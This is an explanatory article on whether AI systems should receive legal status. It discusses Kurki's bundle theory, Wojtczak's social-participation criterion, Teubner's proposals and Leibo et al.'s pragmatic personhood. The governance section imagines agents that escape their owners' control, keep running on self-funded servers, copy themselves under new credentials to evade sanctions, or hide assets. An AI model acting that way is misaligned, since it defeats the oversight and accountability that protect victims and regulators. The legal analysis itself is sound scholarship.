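# Impact as a ground for the legal recognition of AI systems, and how impact could be measured

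## What legal recognition means and what counts as impact

The debate in legal theory and AI policy over the legal recognition of AI systems is about whether an AI system should itself hold a right, duty or legal power, as people and companies do, or whether the law should continue to deal only with the people and companies behind it. Recognition ranges from a single duty to legal personhood, the status of an entity that can hold a substantial set of rights and duties in its own name.

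Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, published an early article on legal recognition for AI systems in 1992. The subject reached politics in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In the same year, Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a humanoid robot called Sophia, which Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, dismisses as a marketing stunt. According to Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, AI systems remain tools and property for now, and their makers and users are responsible for what goes wrong.

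One argument for changing this is that the law should take notice of an AI system itself if the system has a large impact. A system's impact is the difference it makes to decisions, people's legal positions or its surroundings, compared with a baseline in which the system is absent. Whether a large impact is reason enough depends on what "taking notice" would involve.

### Personhood as a bundle

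Lawyers have usually defined a legal person as an entity that holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and argues against it. His alternative, the bundle theory, models personhood on ownership, which lawyers commonly analyse as a cluster of separate entitlements. It treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents", which Kurki sorts by whether the holder has to be able to act.

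| Part of the bundle | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Passive, substantive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; the capacity to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract; the capacity to own property; freedom from being someone's property |
| Passive, remedies | Standing to sue; victim status in criminal law; the capacity to suffer harm that the law recognises |
| Active, competences | The power to use the other incidents without a representative, for example to sign contracts |
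| Active, responsibility | Liability in criminal law, in tort (the law of compensation for wrongs) and elsewhere |

A being can have some parts of legal personhood without the others because the parts require different things of the holder. A newborn has the whole passive half and none of the active half, so a guardian signs for the child and no court holds the child liable. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War were in nearly the reverse position, since the law classed them as property but courts still convicted them of crimes. Some American states let a pet's owner leave money in trust for the animal, and Kurki is willing to count that as one incident of personhood, even though the animal is owned.

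A Virginia statute that gives delivery robots on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian shows why the choice between the two definitions matters. The philosopher David Gunkel reads the wording literally, and on the Orthodox View a robot with rights would be a legal person. Kurki doubts that the robots hold rights, since the same statute gives rights to bicycles, and he reads the provision as shorthand for "apply the pedestrian rules". Even if the robots did hold some rights, they would lack nearly everything in the table. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably compensate its owner rather than the robot.

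Kurki concedes that the bundle theory does not fix how many incidents make a legal person, whereas the Orthodox View draws a clear line between persons and non-persons. This vagueness does little harm in the case of AI, because a legislature would have to decide which incidents to grant anyway, and a list of incidents is more useful for that than the label "person".

### Object, actor or person

Today an AI system is a regulated object, and the rules apply to whoever builds, owns or uses it. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, gives the example of an investment bank's trading software, which buys and sells too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Every trade is still the bank's, made in its name and with its money.

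Proposals for much more autonomous systems can keep to this position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in real time, attaches every obligation to a legal person. An agent without a clear owner cannot enter its registry. An agent cut off from its principal, the person it acts for, loses its authority when its credential expires, and every system under the scheme then refuses it. The proposal leaves open whether the law should one day recognise an ownerless agent as a person.

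*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) coined the term "legal actor" for an entity to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor need not have any rights. Several developers and lawmakers want AI agents to obey the law, but the law addresses persons, so AI agents currently have no legal duties to obey (O'Keefe, 2025, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*). Treating them as legal actors would give them such duties.

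O'Keefe et al. argue that an entity can have legal duties without rights, because the law already allows the reverse. It protects infants, comatose patients and even corpses while imposing fewer duties on them than on competent adults, or none. The historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they acknowledge and reject as a model. They do require that the entity's behaviour respond to legal reasoning. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) is cautious about this requirement, since a system trained by deep learning is not code in the usual sense and its behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. O'Keefe et al. rely instead on the growing ability of language models to reason about law, which may or may not make the models more reliable.

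According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), an AI system recognized as a "fictional" legal person, as companies are, could hold rights and duties, sign contracts, own property and appear in court. Lawmakers could choose which of these to allow.

The boundary between legal actor and legal person depends partly on how the terms are defined. On the loosest version of the Orthodox View, any entity with a duty is a person, so legal actors are not a separate category. On the bundle theory, a legal actor is an entity with one of the many incidents of personhood. Personhood also comes in degrees, which Kurki measures along three dimensions: how far the system's assets and debts are separate from its owner's, how far it can make binding transactions without anyone's approval, and how far it alone is liable. For example, a system could have its own bank balance while its owner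 is still entitled to cancel its contracts.

### Legal status and moral status

Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. An entity can have moral status without legal personhood, or the reverse, as animals and corporations show. The two are easy to confuse because human beings have both.

A corporation can own property, make contracts and pay damages. The law allows this because it is useful, and nobody has to believe that a corporation can suffer. Some theorists do regard corporations as moral persons, but Chesterman observes that this view appeals more to them than to legislators and judges. Rivers and temples have also received legal personality, on grounds that vary with the case.

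Animals are the opposite case, because most people accept that a chimpanzee's pain matters, and cruelty laws reflect this, yet the law generally classes chimpanzees as property. In 2014, a New York appeals court refused campaigners' request to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person. The court reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, though critics pointed out that infants cannot bear them either.

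The same separation would hold for machines. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki imagines a society that comes to think its household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act forbidding gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots do matter for their own sake, they now have a right, but they are no more legal persons than a dog is. They would be much closer to legal personhood if nobody could own them and switching one off counted as attempted homicide. So a finding that an AI system has moral status would not settle its legal status, and a statute making it a legal person would not be evidence that it has feelings.

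### Four kinds of impact

"Impact" covers several things that need separate evidence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a case that involves more than one of them. In it, a founder uses AI agents instead of hiring staff to research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors, with no human oversight after the initial instructions.

The research may change what the founder decides to sell, and the pitch may change where investors put their money. These are impacts on human decisions, and they work through what people believe. A system does not have to be sophisticated to have this kind of impact. Chesterman notes that users of Eliza, a 1960s text program that mostly rephrased their own statements, often thought it understood them, even after being told how it worked.

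A system has an impact on legal positions when it changes who owes what to whom. The bank's trading software does this all day. Kurki's chapter also describes an example from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which a contract ends one side's obligation when an algorithm gives a particular output. The output releases that side from its obligation even though the algorithm has no legal status.

A system can also affect its physical or digital surroundings, meaning whatever it acts on directly, such as roads, machinery, files and other software. Chesterman's example is a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. The impact depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with an empty road, the car caused a death, but a fleet of such cars might have caused more or fewer deaths than human drivers covering the same distance, and one death is not enough to tell which.

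Impact on markets and institutions is the hardest to attribute to a single system. Market prices, for example, depend on everyone who trades. Chesterman describes a trading algorithm wiping a trillion dollars from markets in minutes, but a fall that begins with one program needs many other buyers and sellers to become a crash.

A system can have a large impact of one kind and little of another. The trading software changes thousands of legal positions without persuading anyone, while a chatbot could influence many votes without affecting any contract. A claim that a system "has impact" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the kind of impact and the baseline.

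### The argument and its three readings

Set out in full, the argument from impact has two premises:

1. This AI system makes a large difference, against a stated baseline, to decisions, legal positions, surroundings or institutions.
2. The law should recognise in its own right whatever makes a difference of that size.
3. Therefore the law should recognise this AI system in its own right.

The first premise is a matter of measurement. Most of the dispute is over the second, which is a claim about what law is for. It can be given a strong reading, a different and narrower reading, or a weak reading.

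On the strong reading, enough impact is sufficient for legal recognition, whatever else is true of the system. This would justify recognising things that no one proposes to recognise. Bayern's contracts could just as easily make an obligation depend on a dog's behaviour or the day's temperature, and the weather would then affect people's legal positions. A defender can reasonably restrict the premise to things that act, or that can respond to legal rules, but then recognition depends partly on capacity and impact alone is no longer enough.

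Existing law does not require an entity to have an impact to be a legal person. A newborn is a person from birth, and a subsidiary set up to hold assets is a legal person before it has done anything. An impact requirement is more plausible if it applies only to duties, because there is little point in regulating conduct that affects nobody.

On the weak reading, impact is a reason to consider recognition, but the decision rests on other grounds. Much of the literature goes no further than this. Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence. Future or utopia?*, raises the question of legal personality because AI "increasingly affects the functioning of society" and liability rules mostly predate it. In a passage that Kurki quotes, Chesterman also mentions that AI systems will "play a larger role in society", but the reasons he lists for making them persons are that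 there would be someone to blame when things go wrong and someone to reward when they go right.

Impact may also lead to legal recognition without justifying it. O'Keefe et al. suggest that lawmakers may find it hard to keep withholding rights from AI agents when so much of the economy, social life and the law involves them. This is a prediction about politics, and it could come true even if the argument from impact is bad.

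### Two rationales and four positions

If impact only raises the question of recognition, the answer must rest on other grounds. Chesterman distinguishes two kinds. The law can recognise an entity for instrumental reasons, because doing so is useful, for example to simplify transactions or put liability in a convenient place. It can also do so for inherent reasons, because the entity deserves recognition as an end in itself. He thinks legislatures could make AI systems legal persons today, but that they have no obligation to and should not. On the instrumental rationale, he worries that a manufacturer could send victims to claim damages from a machine that owns nothing. On the inherent rationale, he sees no evidence yet that AI systems are conscious.

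Impact is clearly relevant to the instrumental rationale, since a rule about systems that affect nobody would be useless. But it is nearly irrelevant to the inherent rationale, because a conscious system with no influence on anyone would have as good a claim to protection as one that ran a stock exchange.

Wojtczak (2022) argues in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* that the true criterion of legal status is participation or presence in social life, not sentience or reason. Others would grant status as a tool of government, because AI that acts on its own may be easier to control if the law can address it directly. A third group accepts that impact should have legal consequences but would impose them without personhood, through duties on people and companies or, at most, on AI systems as legal actors. A fourth group holds that only an entity's nature can justify status,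 however much the entity does.

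## The case that a role in social life justifies legal status

Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal theorist at the University of Lodz in Poland, makes participation in social life the criterion of legal status. In her article *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, she uses "legal subjectivity" as another name for legal personhood and accepts the general spirit of Kurki's bundle theory. Polish law already has grades of legal status. Human beings are natural persons, registered companies are legal persons, and some organisations have legal capacity without being legal persons. A 1997 statute treats animals as neither things nor persons but entitles them to respect and care.

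Wojtczak also thinks that calling something a legal subject confers a status rather than describing the thing. She compares it to a judge saying "guilty", which changes the defendant's legal position. If she is right, examining a machine will not show whether it is a legal subject, and the useful question is what leads judges and legislators to confer that status.

### Why Wojtczak rejects sentience and reason

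Writers on AI personhood often compare AI systems to animals or to companies. In Wojtczak's view, both comparisons assume a ranking by similarity to human beings. Humans rank first because they both feel and reason, companies second because they reason through their members, and animals last. Present AI falls somewhere between animals and companies in this ranking, and would move up if it reasoned better or began to feel.

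Her first objection is that the law does not follow this ladder. People in comas are legal persons, and courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible despite their abnormal psychology. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui river as a legal subject. The river example is weaker than it looks, because Wojtczak notes that Māori culture regards certain rivers as sentient and capable of reason.

She also objects that nobody can observe another being's experience. Wojtczak and her colleague Paweł Księżak, a civil lawyer, develop this point with the philosopher David Chalmers's "zombie", an imagined being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) conclude that the law would have to treat zombies as legal subjects, because no official could tell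 a zombie from anyone else. They extend this conclusion to any robot that differed from a zombie only in its hardware. That step is less secure, since a judge assumes that a stranger is conscious partly because the stranger has the same kind of body as the judge, and with a robot the only evidence would be its behaviour.

Finally, Wojtczak doubts that people could agree on how much sentience or reason is enough for legal status. She accepts that being human is sufficient, but thinks a theory based on this would lead to endless disputes about who counts as human.

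These objections make it hard to argue that sentience and reason explain which entities the law already recognizes as persons. They are less effective against the argument that sentience is a reason to recognize new ones.

### The test of absence

Wojtczak's alternative starts from the idea that law is a social practice. She borrows Wittgenstein's example of a person whose right hand puts money into the left, and even writes a deed of gift, without any gift taking place. Likewise, a rule that someone imposes only on herself is not law. Wojtczak reasons that because law exists between members of a society, an entity becomes a legal subject by participating in their relationships.

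An entity can participate in social life without acting. Wojtczak imagines her brother in a coma, doing nothing and aware of nothing. If society counted him as absent, his wife would no longer be his wife or Wojtczak's sister-in-law, so other people's positions still depend on him. The test is whether the network of social relationships would necessarily be different without the entity.

The entity must also have value of a particular kind. A fine painting has value because of its artistic features, but Wojtczak says it does not influence the character of social relationships. What counts is "social-relational" value, which shapes the relationship between the entity and somebody else. Her argument then has four steps:

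1. Law is a practice for ordering relationships within a society.
2. An entity is a candidate for legal status if it is present in those relationships and people value it for its place in them.
3. AI is present in them, or soon will be, and people already find it useful there.
4. Therefore the law should give AI some degree of legal status.

Her evidence for the third step includes robots that provide company or therapy to older people and autistic children. She points out that an adult who treats a teddy bear as a living companion may be sent to a psychiatrist, while people accept attachment to a care robot as useful. This shows that society tolerates such attachments, but it does not show that society regards the robot as a participant.

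The test concerns only legal status. In 2017, a UNESCO commission on the ethics of technology suggested that robots might gain moral status through meaningful relationships with people. Księżak and Wojtczak reject this, partly because they fear it could change how people see the moral status of humans. But their account still involves some moral judgement, because they say a society that values a participant for its own sake will naturally treat it as a legal subject.

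### Roles and functions

A calculator that works out a price performs a function. According to Wojtczak, an AI system that talks to people in a language they understand is closer to having a role, because it can influence their decisions and even their personalities.

The distinction leads her to rank a bot under human supervision above an autonomous car in its claim to legal status, although the car needs less human help. Even the most autonomous car, she argues, is only a means of travel unless it has some special additional features. The bot might persuade someone to sign an agreement, lead a court to a particular verdict, or affect whether a person attempts suicide. Księżak and Wojtczak mention a real case of influence on courts, the software that American judges consult to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

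On this view, keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not weaken a system's claim to legal status, because the claim depends on how the system affects people's dealings with each other. For example, a judge who always makes the final decision may still rely heavily on software.

The ranking is harder to defend in Chesterman's example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, because the death changes the family's relationships as much as anything a bot might say. Wojtczak could answer that the car, like a falling rock, changes relationships only through physical force, whereas the bot does so by communicating. But the argument would then depend on communication, and a reoffending score is a number on a page, much like the output of a calculator.

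### How much status a useful entity gets

Wojtczak expects society to treat a participant in social life as a legal subject if it has value for its own sake. If it is valuable only because it is useful, "the measure and the quality of that value" determine whether it should have some degree of status. Her historical example is ancient Rome, where citizens and slaves were both legal subjects, but slaves had a narrower status.

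Her theory needs measurement here, but she does not offer a scale. "Measure" presumably means the amount of value and "quality" the kind, but it is unclear how to compare a robot that comforts a few hundred patients with a bot that drafts millions of contracts.

The absence test is a rough version of formal counterfactual comparison, and its result depends on what would replace the missing entity. If a shop's customer service bot disappeared, the shop could install another within days and its customers might not notice. Nobody could replace the brother in this way. If the baseline includes substitutes, most AI products would score low, however many people used them. A companion system that had talked to the same person for ten years might score high, but only for that person.

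Value also differs from impact. A bot that talked vulnerable people into suicide would greatly affect them and their families, but no society would consider it valuable, so it would have no claim to legal status under Wojtczak's second condition.

Księżak and Wojtczak propose a "punctual, contextual" legal status for AI, limited to the areas where a system's social role justifies it. In copyright, for example, they would recognise AI as the author of its creative products, with narrow personal rights and perhaps some conditional property rights. The same system could be a legal subject in one relationship and an object in another, so someone might own a system that counted as an author. They add that lawmakers could do this without using the word "person", which might calm some opponents.

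A legislature could grant a status of this kind based only on how far people depend on a system for one kind of task, without having to total the impact of everything the system does. The drawback is that anyone dealing with the system would need to know what it could legally do in that setting.

### Software agents as members of society

Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, similarly observes that people in business and elsewhere already treat autonomous software agents as having identities and performing actions. In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), he argues that this has made the agents "non-human members of society". He would match their legal status to the risks they create rather than make them full legal persons, and he distinguishes three situations.

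| Situation | Legal status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A software agent makes its own decisions on behalf of someone else | Limited legal capacity, as a representative | The agent can conclude contracts for its principal, and its misbehaviour counts as a breach for which the company must answer |
| People and software work together so closely that separating their contributions would be arbitrary | Member of a human-machine association | The association is the party to the contract and is liable for its combined conduct |
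| Many systems interact, and it is difficult or impossible to identify who caused what | Part of a risk pool, whose limits the law sets | The pool is liable, without a search for an individual actor |

Teubner's criterion for a software agent that represents someone is decision under uncertainty. The agent must pursue goals and make choices that nobody can predict, rather than simply react to a stimulus. Teubner therefore makes autonomy central here, while Wojtczak says it is not the most important consideration. Her supervised bot would fit better into his human-machine association. A judge and software could together produce a verdict that neither would have reached alone, although Teubner's proposal is about private law and does not extend to courts.

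Wojtczak's theory makes social participation the criterion for legal status, while Teubner's uses it to explain why private law has a problem and bases the legal solution on the type of risk. Teubner's theory is easier to apply because a court can ask whether an agent made an unpredictable decision without first estimating the agent's value to society.

Participation also figures in predictions about what courts will do. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, place Wojtczak among the moderate writers, who would often decide the question on broad social and political grounds. They expect courts to be reluctant to recognise AI systems without legislation. They cite an analysis of American cases by the legal scholar Banteka, in which the most common condition for treating an artificial entity as a person was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%).

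Novelli and colleagues think that, without a statute, AI systems might first have to gain "de facto legitimacy" by filling social roles over a long period, as corporations did. This makes sustained participation a likely precondition for recognition by courts, but it does not imply that participation would justify recognition.

They also mention survey research in which most people opposed giving AI the same legal protections as humans or corporations. This matters to Wojtczak's argument because her second condition depends on what a society considers valuable. But someone could oppose equal protection and still accept the narrow status that she and Księżak propose.

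### From social fact to legal entitlement

One objection is that AI systems' participation in social life is a fact, and a fact alone cannot show what the law ought to give them. Wojtczak anticipates this in a footnote that links her thesis to the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed mistake of deriving values from facts. She replies that she does not base statements about duties on social facts. She adds that no one can create those facts at will, since even the most unwanted group keeps some social bonds, if only among its own members.

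Księżak and Wojtczak say they want to describe which entities the law treats as subjects and predict what this means for AI, not discuss who deserves legal status. There is no fallacy in that, but Wojtczak's article and the later book both go on to recommend giving AI some legal status, and a description of existing practice is not enough to support that recommendation.

The description also has less support than Wojtczak suggests. She says an article by Dremliuga and colleagues firmly supports her theses. In the passage she quotes, however, they say their cases imply only that a lack of social recognition is a serious obstacle to legal personhood, not that recognition is necessary or sufficient for it.

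Another of Wojtczak's footnotes shows the danger of treating her criterion as a recommendation. In societies that accepted the killing of unwanted newborns, she writes, those children did not count as heirs and had no place in the family tree. Her theory correctly predicts that they had no legal status, because they were not participants, but their lack of participation would be a terrible reason for denying them that status. Wojtczak can reply that human rights now protect every child, and she treats these as rights that lawmakers cannot remove. But then humans have a protection that does not depend on participation, and a critic can reasonably ask whether the basis for it might also apply to some machines, or exclude them.

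The best way to repair the argument is to add the premise that law exists to order the relationships people really have. If so, it will do this badly when it leaves out an important participant. Novelli and colleagues describe a similar warning from Dennis Tuchler, who wrote in 1978 that denying personhood to human-like beings could separate the law from public moral intuitions and make people respect it less. He also worried that granting them rights might weaken humanity's sense of its own value.

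With this premise, the argument no longer moves directly from a fact to an entitlement, but it becomes instrumental. Its supporters would then have to show that recognising an AI system would order people's relationships better than a rule addressed to the system's owner.

### Brands, currencies and recommendation feeds

The absence test also seems too broad. If the euro disappeared, people across much of Europe would have to renegotiate their debts. A recommendation feed affects which strangers meet online, and some of them will marry. Brands influence whom people admire or avoid. Even Wojtczak's painting could end a friendship between two heirs who both wanted it.

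Wojtczak excludes such things partly by appealing to culture, saying that legal cultures such as those of Poland and Italy make it impossible to turn a stone or a doll into a participant in social life. This is probably true today, but the same argument would exclude AI in a society that thought of AI systems as dolls. She could also reply that passing the test only makes something eligible for legal status, and that the measure and quality of its value might still justify none. That reply would do little to exclude the euro, which is extremely valuable.

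A better reply is that an entity must be a party to a relationship, not just affect one. The brother in a coma is a party to a marriage. The euro is only the unit in which a debtor owes a creditor money, and a feed that introduces a couple is not a party to their relationship. This fits Wojtczak's definition of relational value, which concerns the relationship between the valuable entity and another social subject.

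But the reply may also undermine her own favourite example, the bot that sways a verdict, because the bot affects the relationship between a court and a defendant without being a party to it. If influence is enough, both the bot and the feed qualify. If the entity has to be a party, neither does, although a judge who discussed the case with the bot at length would arguably have some sort of relationship with it. Even if that relationship counted, a reoffending score would not qualify.

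The narrower reading is easier to defend, and would leave companion robots and perhaps Teubner's software representatives as the main candidates. It also makes legal status depend less on the size of a system's impact, since a robot that kept one lonely person company could qualify even though a feed with a billion users could not.

### When participation depends on legal status

Wojtczak insists that participation comes before legal status. Her example of the brother does not fit this very well, because marriage is partly a legal institution. His wife became his wife through a legal procedure, so the "social" network that would change without him already includes a legal relationship.

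Companies raise the same difficulty. Księżak and Wojtczak say that under Polish law a company usually becomes present in social life when its founders make an agreement, but is not fully present until it is registered. If registration, which is a legal act, completes the company's participation in social life, then that participation cannot fully explain why the company received its legal status.

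Courts can reason in a similar circle. According to Novelli and colleagues, judges often decide whether to recognise an entity as a person by asking whether it can sue, make contracts or hold constitutional rights, although these abilities result from personhood. Their own prediction is slightly circular too, because it involves AI systems "exercising rights" in practice before the law recognises them, when a system with no rights could at most act as if it had them.

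The best answer is that legal status and participation can develop in stages. A Polish company, for example, can acquire rights, take on obligations and appear in court in its own name after its founding agreement but before it is registered. Limited status allows some activity, which can then support fuller status. The process has to start outside the law, and it plausibly can. People treated pets as companions before campaigners asked for animals to have standing in court, and people can talk to chatbots without a statute that provides for it.

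This answer works well for companionship and less well for commerce. An AI system can gain commercial experience only in someone else's name, as the bank's trading software does. A long record of successful trades would show that the software was useful to the bank, but not that it needed property or contracts of its own, since the trades succeeded without them.

A legislature also has considerable control over the evidence. AI systems can build up a record of making contracts in their own names only if the legislature allows them to, so any such record is partly a product of that decision.

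## The case for legal status as a means of governing AI that acts on its own

Some supporters of legal status make a practical case for it that does not depend on whether society has accepted AI systems as participants. Courts normally award damages against a person or a company, so if neither is legally responsible for an AI system, it could cause harm that nobody has to pay for. If the system had legal status, victims could sue it, regulators could fine it, insurers could cover it and a court could dissolve it, as they can with a company.

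Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set out this argument at length in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, but they put more weight on how freely a society can rearrange it. They think the choice of which rights and duties to give an AI system should depend on what would be useful, not on whether the system is conscious or rational. The holder must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its obligations. People are addressable through their bodies and identity documents, and companies through their registrations and headquarters. Someone would have to create an equivalent for an AI agent.

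### The responsibility gap

Legal status is meant to close the responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm that the law cannot fairly assign to any person or company. This seldom happens with an ordinary machine. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, the driver is responsible for a car accident if the car worked properly, and the manufacturer may be responsible if badly installed brakes failed. An autonomous agent, however, may have no operator, and its makers may be scattered programmers who knew nothing about the field in which it ended up working.

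Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, adds that responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could predict a system's decision or reconstruct it afterwards. This is a serious problem for negligence law, which usually depends on what a careful person would have foreseen.

The term "responsibility gap" covers two problems. Sometimes there are people behind the AI system, but it is hard to prove that any of them was at fault. Sometimes there is nobody to sue. Legal status for the system helps more with the second problem, because a victim who can already sue a solvent company gains little from being able to sue its software too.

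Brensing gives three cases in which he thinks the law is already in difficulty:

- Campaigners applied for patents naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. Authorities in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland refused, because only a human being can be an inventor.
- A self-driving car causes an accident through a decision that its learning algorithm made. The manufacturer did not program that decision and the operator was not in control.
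- In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms interacted in a way that, according to Brensing, no human being intended, predicted or could have prevented.

None of these cases involves harm with nobody to sue. The DABUS dispute was about who should be credited with an invention, and no court had to decide who was liable for harm. The car has a manufacturer and usually an owner. It may be hard to show that either was careless, but a legislature can make one of them pay without proof of carelessness, as many countries already do for defective products.

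The trading firms in the Flash Crash also had names and assets, and making each program a legal person would have added defendants without showing which of them was to blame. Teubner's risk pool, which pays without anyone having to identify an individual actor, fits this case better than personhood.

The best example of an AI causing harm with no one left to sue is hypothetical. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it harms someone. They also describe agents whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

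An ownerless agent may serve a lawful purpose and still become harmful. People might come to trust a system to settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep using it after its owner dies. The system or the world around it could then change until its decisions caused harm.

An agent whose owner dies would usually still have a legal owner, because property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. The heirs might not know the agent exists, but a court that traced them would have someone to deal with. An owner who hides on purpose is a harder problem. Leibo and colleagues expect cases without an identifiable owner to become increasingly common, and much of their argument depends on this forecast.

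### Why a human sponsor might not be enough

A simpler solution would be to require an identifiable person or company to answer for each AI system. Leibo and colleagues consider two versions. An owner holds the system as property and can sell, change or destroy it. A guardian must act for the system's benefit, as a board of directors does for a company, so guardianship already treats the system as a limited kind of person.

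Their first objection is that sponsors may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision that caused the harm. The sponsor would then keep the profits while other people carried the risk. This is a good reason to change the liability rules, but it does not show that the AI system needs legal status of its own, since a legislature could abolish the sponsor's defence.

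They also object that a sponsor can disappear. They call an AI system "escaped" when it acts beyond its owner's control and an "orphan" when its guardian is gone, and they think the law needs a default status for both. This objection is stronger, because a law requiring sponsors does not stop an unsponsored system from doing damage.

Brensing also worries about sponsors who are still present. The legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes visibility requirements to ensure that every AI agent has a legally identifiable human principal. Brensing regards this as a substantial advance for current systems. But he argues that once a system pursues its own goals and adapts its strategy, the named human is only formally responsible, because somebody or something else is making the decisions.

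Formal responsibility can still be valuable. An employer often has to compensate the victims of an employee's mistake without having made the decision that led to it, and the victims are better off with a defendant who can pay. Brensing's point is stronger if the aim is to influence future conduct, because fining someone who cannot control a system will not change how the system behaves.

### Suing, fining, insuring and dissolving

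Maritime law allows a court to proceed against a ship itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). This helps when a ship causes enormous damage and its owner is in another country or behind several shell companies. The court can have the ship arrested and, if the owners do not come forward and satisfy the claim, order the sale of the ship or its cargo and pay the victim from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that after a judgment against an AI agent, a court could similarly seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

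The comparison is helpful, but arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An AI agent may own nothing, and whoever runs it can copy it. Each of the four powers in the argument (to sue, fine, insure and dissolve) therefore needs additional arrangements to work on AI agents.

A court must be able to identify the defendant in a lawsuit, so the agent would have to be registered or have a cryptographic identity that it could not transfer. It would also need assets to pay fines or damages. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, accept that AI agents could be sued in their own names, but say this would clearly require the agents to have assets that a court could seize.

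Leibo and colleagues base their proposal for an AI agent's assets on Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a *peculium*, a separate fund for doing business on the owner's behalf, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Their "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that an agent must have before it can operate.

A fund of this kind guarantees victims some money, but it also limits what they can recover from the owner. If an agent with a fund of €1 million causes €10 million of damage, its victims bear the other €9 million, and the owner may take less care because the owner can lose no more than the fund. The law would have to base the size of the fund on the harm the agent could do. An insurer would need a similar estimate to calculate a premium, so this version of the argument requires a way to measure potential impact even if impact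 is not the ground for the agent's legal status.

Owning property might also give an AI agent a reason to obey the law. Leibo and colleagues cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue from game theory that the threat of losing property can deter an agent that would otherwise have nothing to lose. This will work only if the agent changes its behaviour to protect what it owns, which depends on how it was built and trained. Even then, the agent might hide its money instead of obeying the law.

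Punishment can also satisfy people's wish for justice, remove a faulty system from use, or provide feedback that corrects the system. The last two do not require the system to be a legal person, since an authority could order a company to switch off or retrain a product it owns.

Dissolution is the hardest of the four to achieve. A sanctioned agent might escape punishment by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas a human being cannot easily get a new body and new acquaintances. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. They outline two registration systems that could prevent such escapes.

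In the individualist system, each agent has a permanent identity and may have to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the rules. A registrar checks its code and, if it has a human operator, the operator's identity. An agent that causes harm can lose its registration without affecting similar agents that have done nothing wrong. Other agents must then refuse to deal with it or face sanctions themselves.

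In the relational system, an agent's identity comes from its position among others, for example as the subordinate of one agent and a member of a certain organisation. The agent cannot legally operate outside those relationships. If it causes harm, its supervisors and colleagues may also face sanctions, and any new agent it creates inherits its reputation. Copying itself is therefore a poor way for an agent to escape the consequences, but the system also punishes agents for the conduct of others.

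Both systems depend on the companies that supply the underlying language models to check agents' credentials and refuse service to any agent without them. Leibo and colleagues give these companies that role because large models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable developers, who they assume are already legally accountable.

If model suppliers can refuse service to unregistered agents, they can also refuse service to agents without a human sponsor, which weakens the case against sponsors. The number of ownerless agents would then fall without anyone granting them legal status. Anyone able to run a freely available model on private hardware might avoid both checks. Legal status would still be useful for agents that lost their sponsors after registration, because the register would at least record their identity and assets.

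### Electronic persons

The European Parliament made its request for "electronic persons" in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution treated the new status as a long-term option and also asked the European Commission to consider other ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The Parliament's criterion was autonomy. It had in mind robots that make their own decisions or deal independently with other people, and it did not require them to have a large effect on society. A robot that worked alone on one farm might have qualified, but a simple program would not have, even if millions of people used it.

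More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. They denied that liability for damage by autonomous robots would be impossible to prove, and they thought supporters of the new status overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020, the Parliament said in another resolution, on civil liability for AI, that AI systems did not need legal personality.

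Electronic personhood made little progress partly because the 2017 resolution also proposed insurance and a compensation fund. Either could pay victims without creating a new kind of legal person, and an electronic person would itself need insurance or assets to pay them.

### Chartered Autonomous Entities

Leibo and colleagues propose the Chartered Autonomous Entity as a possible legal status for autonomous agents that pursue goals, and describe variants for other situations.

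| Form | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chartered Autonomous Entity | Perpetuity, property, contract | Mandate adherence, transparency, systemic non-harm, self-maintenance |
| Flexible Autonomous Entity | Perpetuity, property, contract | Transparency, systemic non-harm, self-maintenance |
| Temporary Autonomous Entity | Property, contract | The duties of either form above, plus self-deletion under specified conditions |

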